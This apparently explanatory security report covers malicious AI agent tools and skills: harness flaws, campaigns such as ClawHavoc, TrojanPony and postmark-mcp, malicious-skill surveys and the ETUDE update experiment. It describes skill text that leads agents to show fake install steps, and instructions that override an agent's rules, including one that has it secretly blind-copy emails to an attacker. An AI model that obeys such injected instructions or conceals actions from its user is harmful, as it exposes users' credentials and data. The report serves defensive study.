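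Flaws in two Vercel adapters, which connect a developer's software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode, let code in a sandbox act outside it. The agent works in the sandbox, but some of its tools run on the *host*, the machine outside. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650* explains that malicious code in the sandbox, such as a harmful package or build script, could call those host tools without a request from the model. It could then look up secrets, deploy software or use cloud services. *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same effect for OpenCode.

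In such an attack, the sandbox could work as intended and keep the malicious code away from the host's files, while the harness still ran privileged tools on that code's behalf. GitHub rated the Codex flaw only 6.3, partly because an attacker must already have code running inside the sandbox. That condition is easy to meet when a coding agent downloads packages from strangers. The flaw is probably more serious than its rating for anyone who gave such an agent a tool for deploying software or reading secrets.

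There is little evidence that attackers have used any of these flaws. Google's severity rating includes a code for flaws with a public demonstration but no known attempts to exploit them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722* reports real incidents involving the Codex flaw but identifies none, so it is unclear whether attackers have used it against real victims.

### Developers who got no fix

AWS also maintains Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its bulletin lists only the managed AgentCore service as affected and does not mention Strands. According to trackr.live, developers using the Strands Python toolkit received no fix and have to check incoming requests themselves. The same applies to AgentCore Runtime, which runs a customer's own agent code instead of AWS's managed harness. In August, ThreatCluster also described the Python toolkit as unpatched.

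Leaving this check to developers is defensible. A toolkit runs inside the developer's own program, which can already call any tool directly. The developer knows whether a message came from a customer or from another trusted part of the program, but the toolkit may lack that information. A strict check could also break programs that deliberately run tools without calling a model.

But developers who pass customers' messages to a toolkit may not realise that a message could trigger a tool. They probably assume that only the model can do that, since introductions to agents usually describe it that way. Google and Vercel also distribute their software as packages for developers to build on, and both added checks to the packages themselves. Strands may differ enough to make this harder. Still, a safe default with a clearly labelled way to turn it off would suit most developers better than having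 to write their own check.

### Verifying where a request came from

CoreBreak suggests a simple rule for harness design. Before a harness runs a tool on the model's behalf, it should verify that the model made this particular request. Vercel's repair of the Codex adapter follows the rule closely. According to NVD, the adapter now requires "exact, short-lived, one-time authorization" that matches a request it has observed from the model. Applied to a hypothetical tool called `deploy_site`, the check would go like this:

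1. The model requests `deploy_site` with the input `staging`, which is a test copy of a website.
2. The harness observes this request in the model's output and creates a permission for that tool with that input.
3. When a request to run the tool arrives, the harness compares its name and input with the permission.
4. If they match, the harness runs the tool and cancels the permission. If no matching request arrives, the permission soon expires.

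Malicious code that tries to deploy to `production` fails at step 3 because its input differs from the model's. If it repeats the model's request after the tool has run, it fails because the permission has already been used.

AWS's fix is simpler. Its servers now reject tool requests from callers before they reach the part of the harness that runs tools. This works well when callers have no legitimate reason to send such requests, and it leaves less room for mistakes than matching each one.

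This kind of check establishes only that the model made the request. If a hostile web page has taken control of the model through prompt injection, the model's requests still pass. A malicious `tidy_spacing` also passes, because the model requested it. The check doesn't affect MIOU, since that malware ran without any tool request.

For this reason, a tool with serious effects should also apply its own limits. The shop's refund tool could refuse any amount above the price of the customer's order, whoever asks. With that limit, the harness's mistake would cost the shop much less.

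### Finding tool runs that the model did not request

A company that used one of these products before the fix may want to know whether anyone exploited it. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-18830* advises AWS customers to examine their records of agent use and tool runs from that period, and to keep full message contents long enough to search them later.

The most useful comparison is between two logs, one of the model's replies and one of the tools that actually ran. In this invented example, the website deployment is the entry to investigate:

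| Time | Model log | Tool log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Requests `tidy_spacing` for `report.txt` | |
| 10:02:12 | | Runs `tidy_spacing` for `report.txt` |
| 10:05:40 | | Runs `deploy_site` for `production` |

Each tool run must have its own earlier model request with the same session, tool name and inputs. No two runs may share a request, because otherwise an attacker could repeat an approved action without leaving an unmatched log entry.

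The model log has to come from a source the attacker can't alter, such as the service that runs the model. The session history is a poor substitute because an attacker who exploited the Google flaw could already change it, so a forged entry might look like a genuine request. The tool log should come from the tool or the machine it runs on, since a harness that mishandled a request may also record it wrongly.

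Some tool runs with no matching decision by the model are harmless. Claude Code's hooks run automatically at set points, people sometimes start a tool by hand, and software may retry a call after a network failure. These runs would be easy to exclude if the harness recorded the reason for each run.

The comparison would miss MIOU because no tool call appears in either log. An investigator would need the operating system's record of when the server started, which other programs it launched and where it connected. A download and a new hidden process before the first model request would be a strong reason to look further, though some legitimate servers also install packages when they first start.

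## What has malicious tool code done on users' machines?

Hu and colleagues list 13 things that a malicious tool can do to an agent and its user, grouped by three properties that security engineers try to protect. *Confidentiality* means only permitted people can read data, *integrity* means nobody changes data or code without permission, and *availability* means the system works when its user needs it.

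| Property | Behaviour | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Remote data exfiltration | Sends the user's prompt and the record of the agent's actions to the attacker |
| Confidentiality | Local data exfiltration | Saves the same information in a local file for later theft |
| Confidentiality | File-to-remote exfiltration | Sends away files that hold the agent's memory, reference documents or credentials |
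| Confidentiality | Credential harvesting | Searches the `.env` file for credentials |
| Confidentiality | Credential abuse | Uses stolen credentials on outside services, for example to run up a bill |
| Integrity | Malicious database injection | Adds false records to the agent's memory or reference documents |
| Integrity | Local file deletion | Deletes the files that hold memory, documents or credentials |
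| Integrity | Database record deletion | Deletes single entries from them |
| Integrity | Remote program downloading | Fetches malicious code from the attacker |
| Availability | CPU hijacking | Takes over the main processor |
| Availability | GPU hijacking | Takes over the graphics processor |
| Availability | Response time amplification | Makes the tool slow to reply |
| Availability | File encryption | Locks the files that hold memory, documents or credentials |

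One attack often combines several of these. A tool might download a program, which then finds the user's passwords and sends them away.

Hu and colleagues chose behaviours that matter especially for agents rather than listing everything malware does, so their table has no row for surviving a restart, weakening antivirus software, recording keystrokes or replacing a copied cryptocurrency address. Real campaigns have used malware capable of all four, and the malware in MIOU's fake MCP servers could replace copied addresses. The behaviours in the availability rows are still mostly theoretical. Investigators reported no locked files or hijacked processors in the cases below, where the attackers mainly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and private messages.

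### Installing software

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In February 2026 the security company Koi announced that it had found 341 malicious skills there (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as useful tools, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. Each had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program. Windows users were told to download and run it, and Mac users were told to paste in an installation script. The Windows program was a *trojan* (malware that poses as something useful) that could record keystrokes. The Mac script installed Atomic Stealer, an information stealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

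Trend Micro, a security company, examined skills that spread Atomic Stealer on ClawHub and SkillsMP and found that the attackers used agents as trusted go-betweens. The agent read the same documentation as the user, and the skill's text led it to show the user fake setup steps. A dialogue box then asked for the user's password. The model's context contained the false claim about a helper program, but not the helper's code.

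ClawHavoc is therefore only partly a case of malicious tool code, since a person usually ran the malware by hand. Better model training could help here, because the suspicious instruction was in text the model could read. A model that warned users against running an unknown download would have stopped many of these infections. With the malicious `tidy_spacing`, the model has no such text to examine.

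Koi also found two skills with the attack hidden in their own code. Both searched Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and contained hundreds of lines of working code. Whenever someone ran an ordinary search, one added line gave the attacker a live command line on the user's computer, where the attacker could run any command and install more software. The search then ran as advertised, so neither the user nor the model had an obvious reason to suspect anything. The attacker's server was still active when Koi contacted it.

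Koi discovered all of this by checking every skill on the ClawHub marketplace. Its researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding. Another group, OpenSourceMalware, examined ClawHub separately and found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and a further 386 published between 31 January and 2 February. Both reports list the same attacker's server, so they almost certainly describe the same operation, although their counts differ.

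Sources may not all agree on which malware was involved. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, calls the Mac program NovaStealer. One piece of malware often has several names, and both names here refer to software that steals credentials, so the disagreement makes little difference to a victim.

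The security company AIR reported a later campaign, TrojanPony, on 26 November 2026. Since July, attackers had been publishing "improved" copies of popular Claude Code skills and plugins on GitHub. Users didn't need to install a separate helper for the attack to work. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that the copies worked like the originals apart from the payload.

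ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes one skill that launched malware during installation and another that launched it every time someone used the skill's main function. An agent could trigger the second skill's malware just by doing what its user asked. The malware weakened Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which could download further parts, including one that steals credentials.

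Neither Zahn nor ThreatRoundup describes what appeared in the agent's context. The skill launched a bundled program with a plausible name, so even an agent that saw the launch would have learned little from it. A user who looked through the folder had a better chance of noticing the malware. ThreatRoundup advises treating any skill that includes a Windows program file as suspect. On 29 November the skill directory skills.sh still listed one of the fakes, with passes from three automated security scanners.

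Other criminal groups have also tried to distribute malware this way. *New AgentBaiting Campaign Delivers SmartLoader Via Fake AI Skills and MCP Servers* (2026), from RH-ISAC, an organisation that shares security warnings among retailers and hotels, describes a campaign that spread malware through trustworthy-looking GitHub projects and public catalogues of agent tools.

### Stealing credentials

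According to Koi, Atomic Stealer takes:

- the passwords that macOS stores in its keychain
- data from Chrome, Safari, Firefox and other browsers
- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- remote-login keys and the history of typed commands
- files from the desktop, the documents folder and other common places

The version that Trend Micro analysed also took the password stores of KeePass, a popular password manager, but ignored `.env` files. This is a little surprising, because agents commonly keep their keys in `.env`, and it is the only place that Hu and colleagues' definition of credential harvesting covers. The criminals probably took a general-purpose stealer and used skills only to deliver it. A test that plants a fake key in `.env` and waits for a program to read it would miss this version.

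Koi found that a skill posing as a weather tool read OpenClaw's own `.env` file and sent the contents to a public web service that collects incoming messages. Koi does not report that it took anything else. The model could have known about the theft only by reading the skill's code.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. An attacker with the agent's keys may be able to send messages or open documents in the user's name, and the service receives what looks like a normal request. Removing the skill doesn't cancel keys it has already sent to an attacker, so the user has to replace each one.

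TrojanPony is the clearest example of what attackers do with a stolen credential. ThreatRoundup reports that the attackers used a stolen GitHub token to alter 20 legitimate projects belonging to one developer, including a programming tutorial with 3,300 stars. They added the malware and an automated job that sends the projects' stored secrets to a Telegram chat. People who had trusted this developer for years could then download a trojan from the same projects they already used.

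ThreatRoundup doesn't report how the attackers got the token. A fake skill may have stolen it, or the attackers may have bought it or found it in an earlier leak. The altered projects are strong evidence that a real developer was harmed, but weaker evidence that the skills caused the harm.

The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, the case behind Xu and colleagues' benchmark, also carried an information stealer. People looking for a tool to remove personal information probably have sensitive documents on the same computer, which would make them attractive targets.

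### Sending data away

Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their software. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm that let agents send email through Postmark. It was a copy of Postmark's own server, published under the same name. From version 1.0.16 it also blind-copied the developer on every email, so recipients couldn't see that the developer was getting a copy.

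Koi, which discovered the theft, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice to a client:

1. The model requests the email tool with the client's address, a subject and the text.
2. The harness passes the request to `postmark-mcp`, possibly after the user approves it.
3. The server adds the developer's address as a hidden recipient and hands the email to Postmark.
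4. Postmark delivers the email to the client and the copy to the developer.
5. The server reports success, and the agent tells the user that the invoice has gone out.

The user and the model both have an accurate account of what they asked for. The client has the invoice, and nothing in the conversation is false. This closely resembles the situation in Xu and colleagues' proof.

The theft also required very little access. The server misused an email that the agent had given it for a legitimate reason, without searching the disk or stealing a key. The closest row in Hu and colleagues' table is remote data exfiltration. A network log would probably not have revealed the theft, because the copy left through Postmark, where the tool was supposed to connect. The evidence was in the email records, and Koi advises users to search them for the hidden address.

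According to Koi, the developer may have received password resets, invoices or internal memos, depending on what people sent. A password-reset email could give whoever reads it access to another account, so this kind of exfiltration can lead to credential theft.

Koi's automated risk engine flagged the change in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the single added line. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, confirms that version 1.0.16 copied emails.

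ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Koi wonders whether money troubles or an outside offer led the developer to betray users whose trust the tool had earned over 15 clean versions, but two days is too short to earn much trust. It seems more likely that the developer planned the theft from the start, or at least that users trusted the package because of Postmark's name.

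### Staying on the machine

MopsStealer, the trojan in TrojanPony, poses as a standard part of Windows and uses the system's task scheduler to start again after a reboot. Deleting the fake skill does not remove it. Zahn recommends reinstalling Windows and then using a clean device to change every password and token that the infected computer had stored or used. Otherwise, an attacker who can still download new components to the machine could steal the new passwords too.

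The Atomic Stealer version that Trend Micro examined did not set itself up to run again after a restart. This makes it easier to remove but not much less harmful, because it copies passwords and wallet keys soon after it starts, and the thief can use these until the victim replaces them or moves the money.

Malicious tools can also persist without any special technique, because the harness starts them again whenever the user needs them. Deleting `postmark-mcp` from npm stopped new installations, but existing copies kept sending emails to the developer until their users removed them. Koi suspected that the developer was counting on this. The Polymarket skills persisted in the same way, because each new search gave the attacker another connection to the computer.

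Uninstalling a malicious tool is more effective in some cases than in others. Removing `postmark-mcp` stops the theft of emails, but the developer keeps those already copied. After MopsStealer or the Polymarket skills, deleting the skill's folder may not be enough, because the attackers could have installed other software.

### How many people were harmed?

None of the main reports on ClawHavoc, TrojanPony or `postmark-mcp` gives a victim count. Most of their figures are for things that are easy to see from outside, such as skills, project copies and downloads.

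| Case | Published number | What it counts | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | 335 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | No count of infected users |
| TrojanPony | 487 | GitHub projects containing the malware | Attackers altered 20 projects of one developer |
| `postmark-mcp` | 1,643 | Downloads of all versions | The code copied every email, but Koi names no victim |

IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on AIR's research, breaks down TrojanPony's 487 projects. Of these, 413 were surviving *forks*, or copies of a project made by other GitHub accounts. Another 51 belonged to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 were the altered legitimate projects and three were fake AI desktop applications. According to ThreatRoundup, bots made 50 forks of the fake game, so a fork doesn't necessarily mean that a person was interested in the project. Five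 malicious projects had a total of 2,482 stars, but the researchers suspect that the attackers inflated those too.

For `postmark-mcp`, Koi made a rough estimate and openly called it a guess. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, treated each of these as an organisation and supposed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

$$1{,}500 \times 0.20 = 300 \text{ organisations}$$

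$$300 \times 10 = 3{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad 300 \times 50 = 15{,}000 \text{ emails a day}$$

Of these numbers, only the weekly download count is a measurement. Automated systems also download npm packages, and one developer may download the same package many times. If 2% of the downloads were in active use, the estimate would fall to 300 to 1,500 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, so the tool was less established than the weekly figure suggests. Some of those downloads must have been of the clean versions. The package's life was short because Koi published its report on 25 September, ten days after the first upload, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

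TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers research by the security company Zenity on attackers who copied skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, despite the article's headline. Copies downloaded before the attackers added the malicious code may have done no harm unless they were later updated.

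The true numbers could still be high. A victim whose passwords appear for sale months later is unlikely to trace the theft to a skill that worked perfectly. MIOU's clipboard thefts were easier to measure only because cryptocurrency payments are public. To measure most of the other thefts, an outside investigator would need access to the attackers' servers or reports from victims who had worked out what happened.

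## How common are malicious tools?

Published estimates of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 20%. The lowest comes from the most careful survey, in which Liu and colleagues ran the suspicious skills and reviewed the results by hand. The highest come from a new marketplace under attack and from a collection of files people had uploaded for checking. All the estimates concern skills, so they are little help in judging how common malicious MCP servers are.

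### A survey of 98,380 skills

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues collected the skills listed on two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp. Both mainly index public GitHub projects, and neither enforces any vetting. The researchers narrowed the collection in three steps:

1. They searched every skill's scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting credentials or downloading and running outside code. A language model, GPT-5.2, also read the instructions, because fixed patterns often miss hostile prose.
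2. They ran each flagged skill in its own isolated container and recorded its network traffic, its file changes and its requests to the operating system.
3. Two researchers separately reviewed every skill that had done something suspicious when run.

| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | | 100% |
| Flagged by static checks | 4,287 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
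| Suspicious sign when run | 762 | 17.8% | 0.77% |
| Confirmed malicious | 157 | 20.6% | 0.16% |

The containers held only decoy credentials, such as fake service keys and remote-login keys. A skill may read a key as part of normal setup, but one that sends a fake key to an undocumented address has almost certainly tried to steal it. The researchers ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, within a 60-second limit. A skill went to manual review if it sent out a decoy, contacted an address that its documentation didn't mention, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain higher permissions.

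The reviewers read the logs and the code, compared them with the skill's stated purpose, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both gave it at least a 2, meaning "probable". Most of the other 605 skills were harmless tools that need to perform sensitive operations, such as credential managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

The registries later removed all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, which seems a little generous. A registry has few reasons to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware, so it might also have removed some that were reported by mistake.

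### One actor and two kinds of attack

A single attacker published 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each posed as a skill for a different well-known brand, and all shared the same 26 lines of text. The attacker assured users that their credentials were safe, while the skills installed software from the attacker's server.

Without this actor, 72 malicious skills remain, and the share falls from 0.16% to 0.07%. If all 85 of the actor's skills were on skillsmp, as their labels suggest, removing them lowers the confirmed share there from 0.19% to 0.07%, close to the 0.08% on skills.rest. One busy publisher can therefore double a registry's rate even if the number of attackers stays the same.

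Liu and colleagues also found that attackers tended to use one of two techniques. Some skills download and run outside code, usually to steal data. Others contain instructions that override the agent's normal rules. The paper's figures give this breakdown:

| | Overrides the agent's instructions | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and runs outside code | 8 | 110 |
| Does not | 16 | 23 |

The paper calls the group of 110 (70.1%) "Data Thieves" and the group of 16 (10.2%) "Agent Hijackers". If the two techniques were unrelated, about 18 skills would use both:

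$$\frac{118 \times 24}{157} \approx 18$$

Only eight did, so the paper concludes that these are separate strategies. One hijacking skill told the agent to blind-copy every email to the attacker and not tell the user. `postmark-mcp` had the same effect through its code.

The prolific actor also skews this split. At least 83 of its 85 skills downloaded and ran outside code, which leaves at most 35 such skills among the other attackers' 72. Between 14 and 16 of those 72 only manipulated the agent. Among these attackers, data theft therefore outnumbered agent manipulation by roughly two to one, compared with seven to one in the full set. The prolific actor's template may also partly explain the small overlap between the techniques.

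### How many malicious skills did the survey miss?

Liu and colleagues describe their count of 157 as a lower bound. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and they re-examined only 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills that they had not confirmed as malicious. Of those 413, 1.9% were attacks the test missed because they needed several sessions, and 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained dormant triggers, which wait for a condition that didn't arise during the 60-second test.

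If the sample is typical, adding the missed attacks raises the malicious share to

$$\frac{157 + 0.019 \times 4{,}130}{98{,}380} \approx 0.24\%.$$

Counting every dormant trigger as malicious would raise it to

$$\frac{157 + (0.019 + 0.932) \times 4{,}130}{98{,}380} \approx 4.2\%.$$

The second figure is almost certainly much too high. Ordinary software often contains code that runs only under certain conditions, and nobody observed these skills doing harm. The figure also fits poorly with the manual review, where most of the 605 unconfirmed skills turned out to be harmless. But the survey can't show how many of the dormant skills would eventually have attacked someone, and that number affects the total far more than the 1.9% does.

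### MalSkillBench and VirusTotal

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones for testing detectors. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills and took 27 more to check that detection tools worked with the collection. The other 703 came from public registries and sharing platforms. The researchers chose the nearly equal mix of malicious and harmless skills for testing, so it isn't evidence of how common malicious skills are.

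The 703 real skills show what attackers publish, and they are fairly repetitive. Of these, 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite, like the helper program in ClawHavoc, and two accounts published 81%. A detector could therefore do well on this collection by learning to recognise one campaign.

VirusTotal is a service that checks uploaded files with many security programs. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which VirusTotal judged 6,637 (18.5%) to be malicious. People often upload a file because something about it worries them, and security companies upload malware they have already found, so 18.5% is a poor estimate of how likely a skill from a registry is to be malicious.

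VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills. In these, the harmful part is a plain-language instruction to the agent. The other 38%, about 2,500 skills, make up 7.0% of all submissions. Some of the samples are demonstrations with harmless payloads, although people submitted them as installable skills. Only 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%) hid their instructions from someone reading the file in the usual way.

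Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. They labelled 632 separate uses of an attack technique in their 157 skills, and 84.2% were in the main instruction file, compared with 8.5% in scripts. But the 84.2% includes instructions to download and run a program. In those cases, code still does the damage, but it isn't in the skill when a scanner examines it.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, report that prompt injection was nearly absent from their 703 real skills. The disagreement is probably mostly about labels. They classify a fake prerequisite as impersonation of a software dependency, while VirusTotal would count many of the same skills as having a plain-language payload. *MalSkillBench* isn't entirely consistent, because it also uses a skill with a fake prerequisite as its example of prompt injection. Counts of "malicious skills" therefore can't be read as counts of malicious tool code.

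### Why the estimates differ so much

Three other security companies have published figures that allow a rough comparison. Snyk's *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) found 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills. The antivirus company ESET classified more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The 20% estimate comes from Cisco. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco as attributing over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub to ClawHavoc.

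| Source | Collection | Malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two registries, January 2026 | 157 | 0.16% | Isolated runs and manual review |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 skills, first half of 2026 | Over 3,000 | 0.33% | ESET's classification |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, February 2026 | 76 payloads | 1.9% | Payloads confirmed by Snyk |
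| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted skills, October 2026 | 6,637 | 18.5% | Automated analysis |
| Cisco, in Ou and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Over 800 | About 20% | Skills attributed to one campaign |

ClawHub's growth explains part of the gap. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, it had about 4,000 skills. Guo and colleagues later put the total at more than 64,000. The same 800 skills would be only 1.25% of that, even if ClawHub had removed none of them. A campaign can easily make up a large share of a small, new marketplace, and that share shrinks as other people publish skills.

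Snyk also examined about 4,000 skills but confirmed roughly a tenth as many malicious payloads as Cisco, so sample size can't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues say Snyk's sample came from ClawHub alone, while Snyk refers to several major marketplaces. The companies may also have counted at different points in the campaign and its clean-up, or required different evidence. In the same month as Snyk's report, VirusTotal found 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub user among the roughly 3,000 OpenClaw skills it had analysed.

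The reported rate depends on what is counted at least as much as on which collection is studied. Snyk found a critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, seven times the share with malicious payloads. ESET called about 25,000 skills, or 2.8%, suspicious, eight times the share it called malicious. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the static checks flagged 27 times as many skills as the full process confirmed.

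Many of the extra skills are just carelessly written. In its February analysis, VirusTotal separates deliberately harmful skills from those with poor security, such as passwords written into the code or more permissions than they need, and links the second kind to people publishing AI-generated code without much checking. Other skills need risky abilities to work. ESET found that 23% of the skills it analysed execute commands for users and 18% modify files, as `tidy_spacing` does, but fewer than 1% send gathered data to an outside destination.

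The most believable estimate is that a few tenths of a percent of skills in large open registries were malicious in the first half of 2026. The survey by Liu and colleagues and ESET's much larger count both give roughly this figure, despite their different methods. The risk was clearly higher on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, probably between Snyk's 1.9% and Cisco's 20%.

It is harder to tell whether the share of malicious tools is rising. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. But when Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January, so the number of malicious skills could have grown several-fold while their share fell. Counts without a total, such as the one in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware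 to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026), can't show whether the share has risen.

### What the counts leave out

Liu and colleagues' survey excludes private projects, skills that people share directly, tools that companies distribute internally, and AI companies' official collections. Official collections are probably safer than open registries. Private tools could be safer or more dangerous, since they attract fewer criminals but also fewer outside researchers.

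The survey also excludes MCP servers and the ordinary software packages that a harmless-looking tool may load. `postmark-mcp` and MIOU's two fake servers prove that malicious MCP servers exist, but calculating a rate from these three known cases would require knowing how many servers were examined. Applying the 0.16% to MCP servers would be a guess, because they have different publishers and reach users in different ways.

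Even a perfect count of malicious skills wouldn't measure how many people they infect. Suppose someone installs ten skills chosen at random from a registry where 0.16% are malicious. The chance of getting at least one malicious skill is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0016)^{10} \approx 1.6\%.$$

Using VirusTotal's 18.5% instead of 0.16% would give a result of 87%, another sign that the figure doesn't describe ordinary installations. Users also don't choose skills at random. They pick ones that rank highly in searches or look popular, and attackers work hard to make malicious skills do both. Each malicious skill also counts once, whether it has no users or a million. The malicious family with 1.7 million downloads that TechRadar reported may therefore matter more than hundreds of skills that nobody installed. To estimate infections, researchers would need to know which versions people installed, whether the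 malicious part ran, and what it could access on each machine.

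## Why can a tool that passed review become unsafe later?

A security review covers one version of a tool, but a harness may save the user's permission under the tool's name. Suppose a company's security team checks version 1.0 of `tidy_spacing` and finds nothing wrong:

1. A user installs version 1.0 and tells the harness to always allow `tidy_spacing`.
2. The author publishes version 1.1, which still tidies documents but also copies the user's keys to a stranger's computer.
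3. The user's laptop fetches version 1.1, perhaps automatically when the harness next starts the tool.
4. The name, description and input list haven't changed, so the harness applies the saved permission and runs the new code.

Nobody has reviewed version 1.1, and the user may not know it exists. Asking the user to approve every call doesn't help much, because the approval prompt looks the same as before. Red Hat (2026) describes a similar weakness in Claude Code plugins. Anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever code is in the developer's project at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

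### The ETUDE experiment

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, call this problem the *tool update gap*. They classify attacks by whether the harmful part arrives before anyone approves the tool or in a later update, and by whether the tool's own code does the harm or its description includes instructions for the model to make an extra, harmful call. They call harmful code that arrives in an update ETUDE.

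The researchers tested seven harnesses: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the main experiment all seven ran the same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so the results for Claude Code and Codex don't measure Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The tool removed stray spaces and blank lines from a text, much as `tidy_spacing` does. The user asked only for a clean text, while the attack had one of three goals:

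- read a file of fake credentials and send it to a receiver run by the researchers
- place an order through a test service
- overwrite a separate research note with a particular text

An attack counted as successful only if it was confirmed at the receiver, in the service or in the note. Each harness ran each goal in five rounds of 20 tasks, for a total of 2,100 planned tasks per type of attack.

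| | The tool's code acts directly | Instructions ask the model to act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful before approval | 0 of 2,100 (0%) | 60 of 2,100 (2.9%) |
| Harmful after an update | 2,098 of 2,100 (100%, rounded) | 424 of 2,100 (20.2%) |

Users would have had little reason for suspicion, since the agent still delivered the complete clean text in 99.6% of the ETUDE tasks.

The low numbers in the first row are mostly due to a code reviewer that the researchers added for the experiment. It combined a Cisco scanner with GLM-5.3-Flash and examined each tool before its first use, but not after an update. It stopped all 105 rounds in which the original code was harmful and 95 of the 105 in which the instructions were harmful. The harnesses don't include this reviewer by default, and without it, a tool that was harmful from the start would probably have succeeded about as often as ETUDE.

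In the second row, instructions did much worse than code because they worked only if the model followed them. It didn't follow them in 1,440 of the 2,060 tasks that went ahead. The harness also made a large difference. The same model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code, but never in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suggest that the harnesses' own prompts may affect whether the model treats the added instructions as part of the normal procedure.

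The 20.2% somewhat understates the harm from instructions. Agents overwrote the research note in 42.4% of the tasks with that goal, but wrote the exact text the attacker wanted in only 14.4%. If any overwriting counts as a success, the overall rate rises to 29.5%.

The paper's abstract gives ETUDE a lower success rate, 97.6%, because that figure also covers other models. The researchers repeated the credential theft on all seven harnesses with Qwen-3.8-27B and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the latter with its thinking mode on and off. These 21 additional combinations of model and harness had an average success rate of 95.2%. The paper's tables reproduce the 97.6% if each combination counts equally:

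$$\frac{21 \times 99.9\% + 21 \times 95.2\%}{42} \approx 97.6\%$$

By the same calculation, the success rate of instructions added by an update falls from 20.2% to 12.5%.

A separate test on four harnesses used a tool that makes calendar files and one that calculates statistics from tables. The attack worked every time with the calendar tool and 88.8% of the time with the statistics tool. In the 33 failures with the research note as the target, the model had sent the statistics tool badly formed data, so the tool could neither do its job nor carry out the attack. The failures are therefore not evidence that the model resisted the attack.

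A success rate near 100% is expected, because a program that runs normally does what its author wrote. It is more useful to know that all seven harnesses ran the new code under the old permission. The researchers wrote the tools, loaded the updates and answered any approval prompts themselves, so the experiment can't measure how quickly a harmful update would spread among real users.

### Skills that changed after review

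Criminals have already used this delay. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copies appeared on skills.sh, Vercel's skill directory, on 5 July 2026. They were identical to the originals then, so a reviewer would have been right to pass them.

On 11 July the attacker made the skills harmful. Agents that followed the new setup instructions ran a program that searched more than 100 file locations for credentials and sent out any it found. The skills were on the directory's trending list that day. They stayed available until 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

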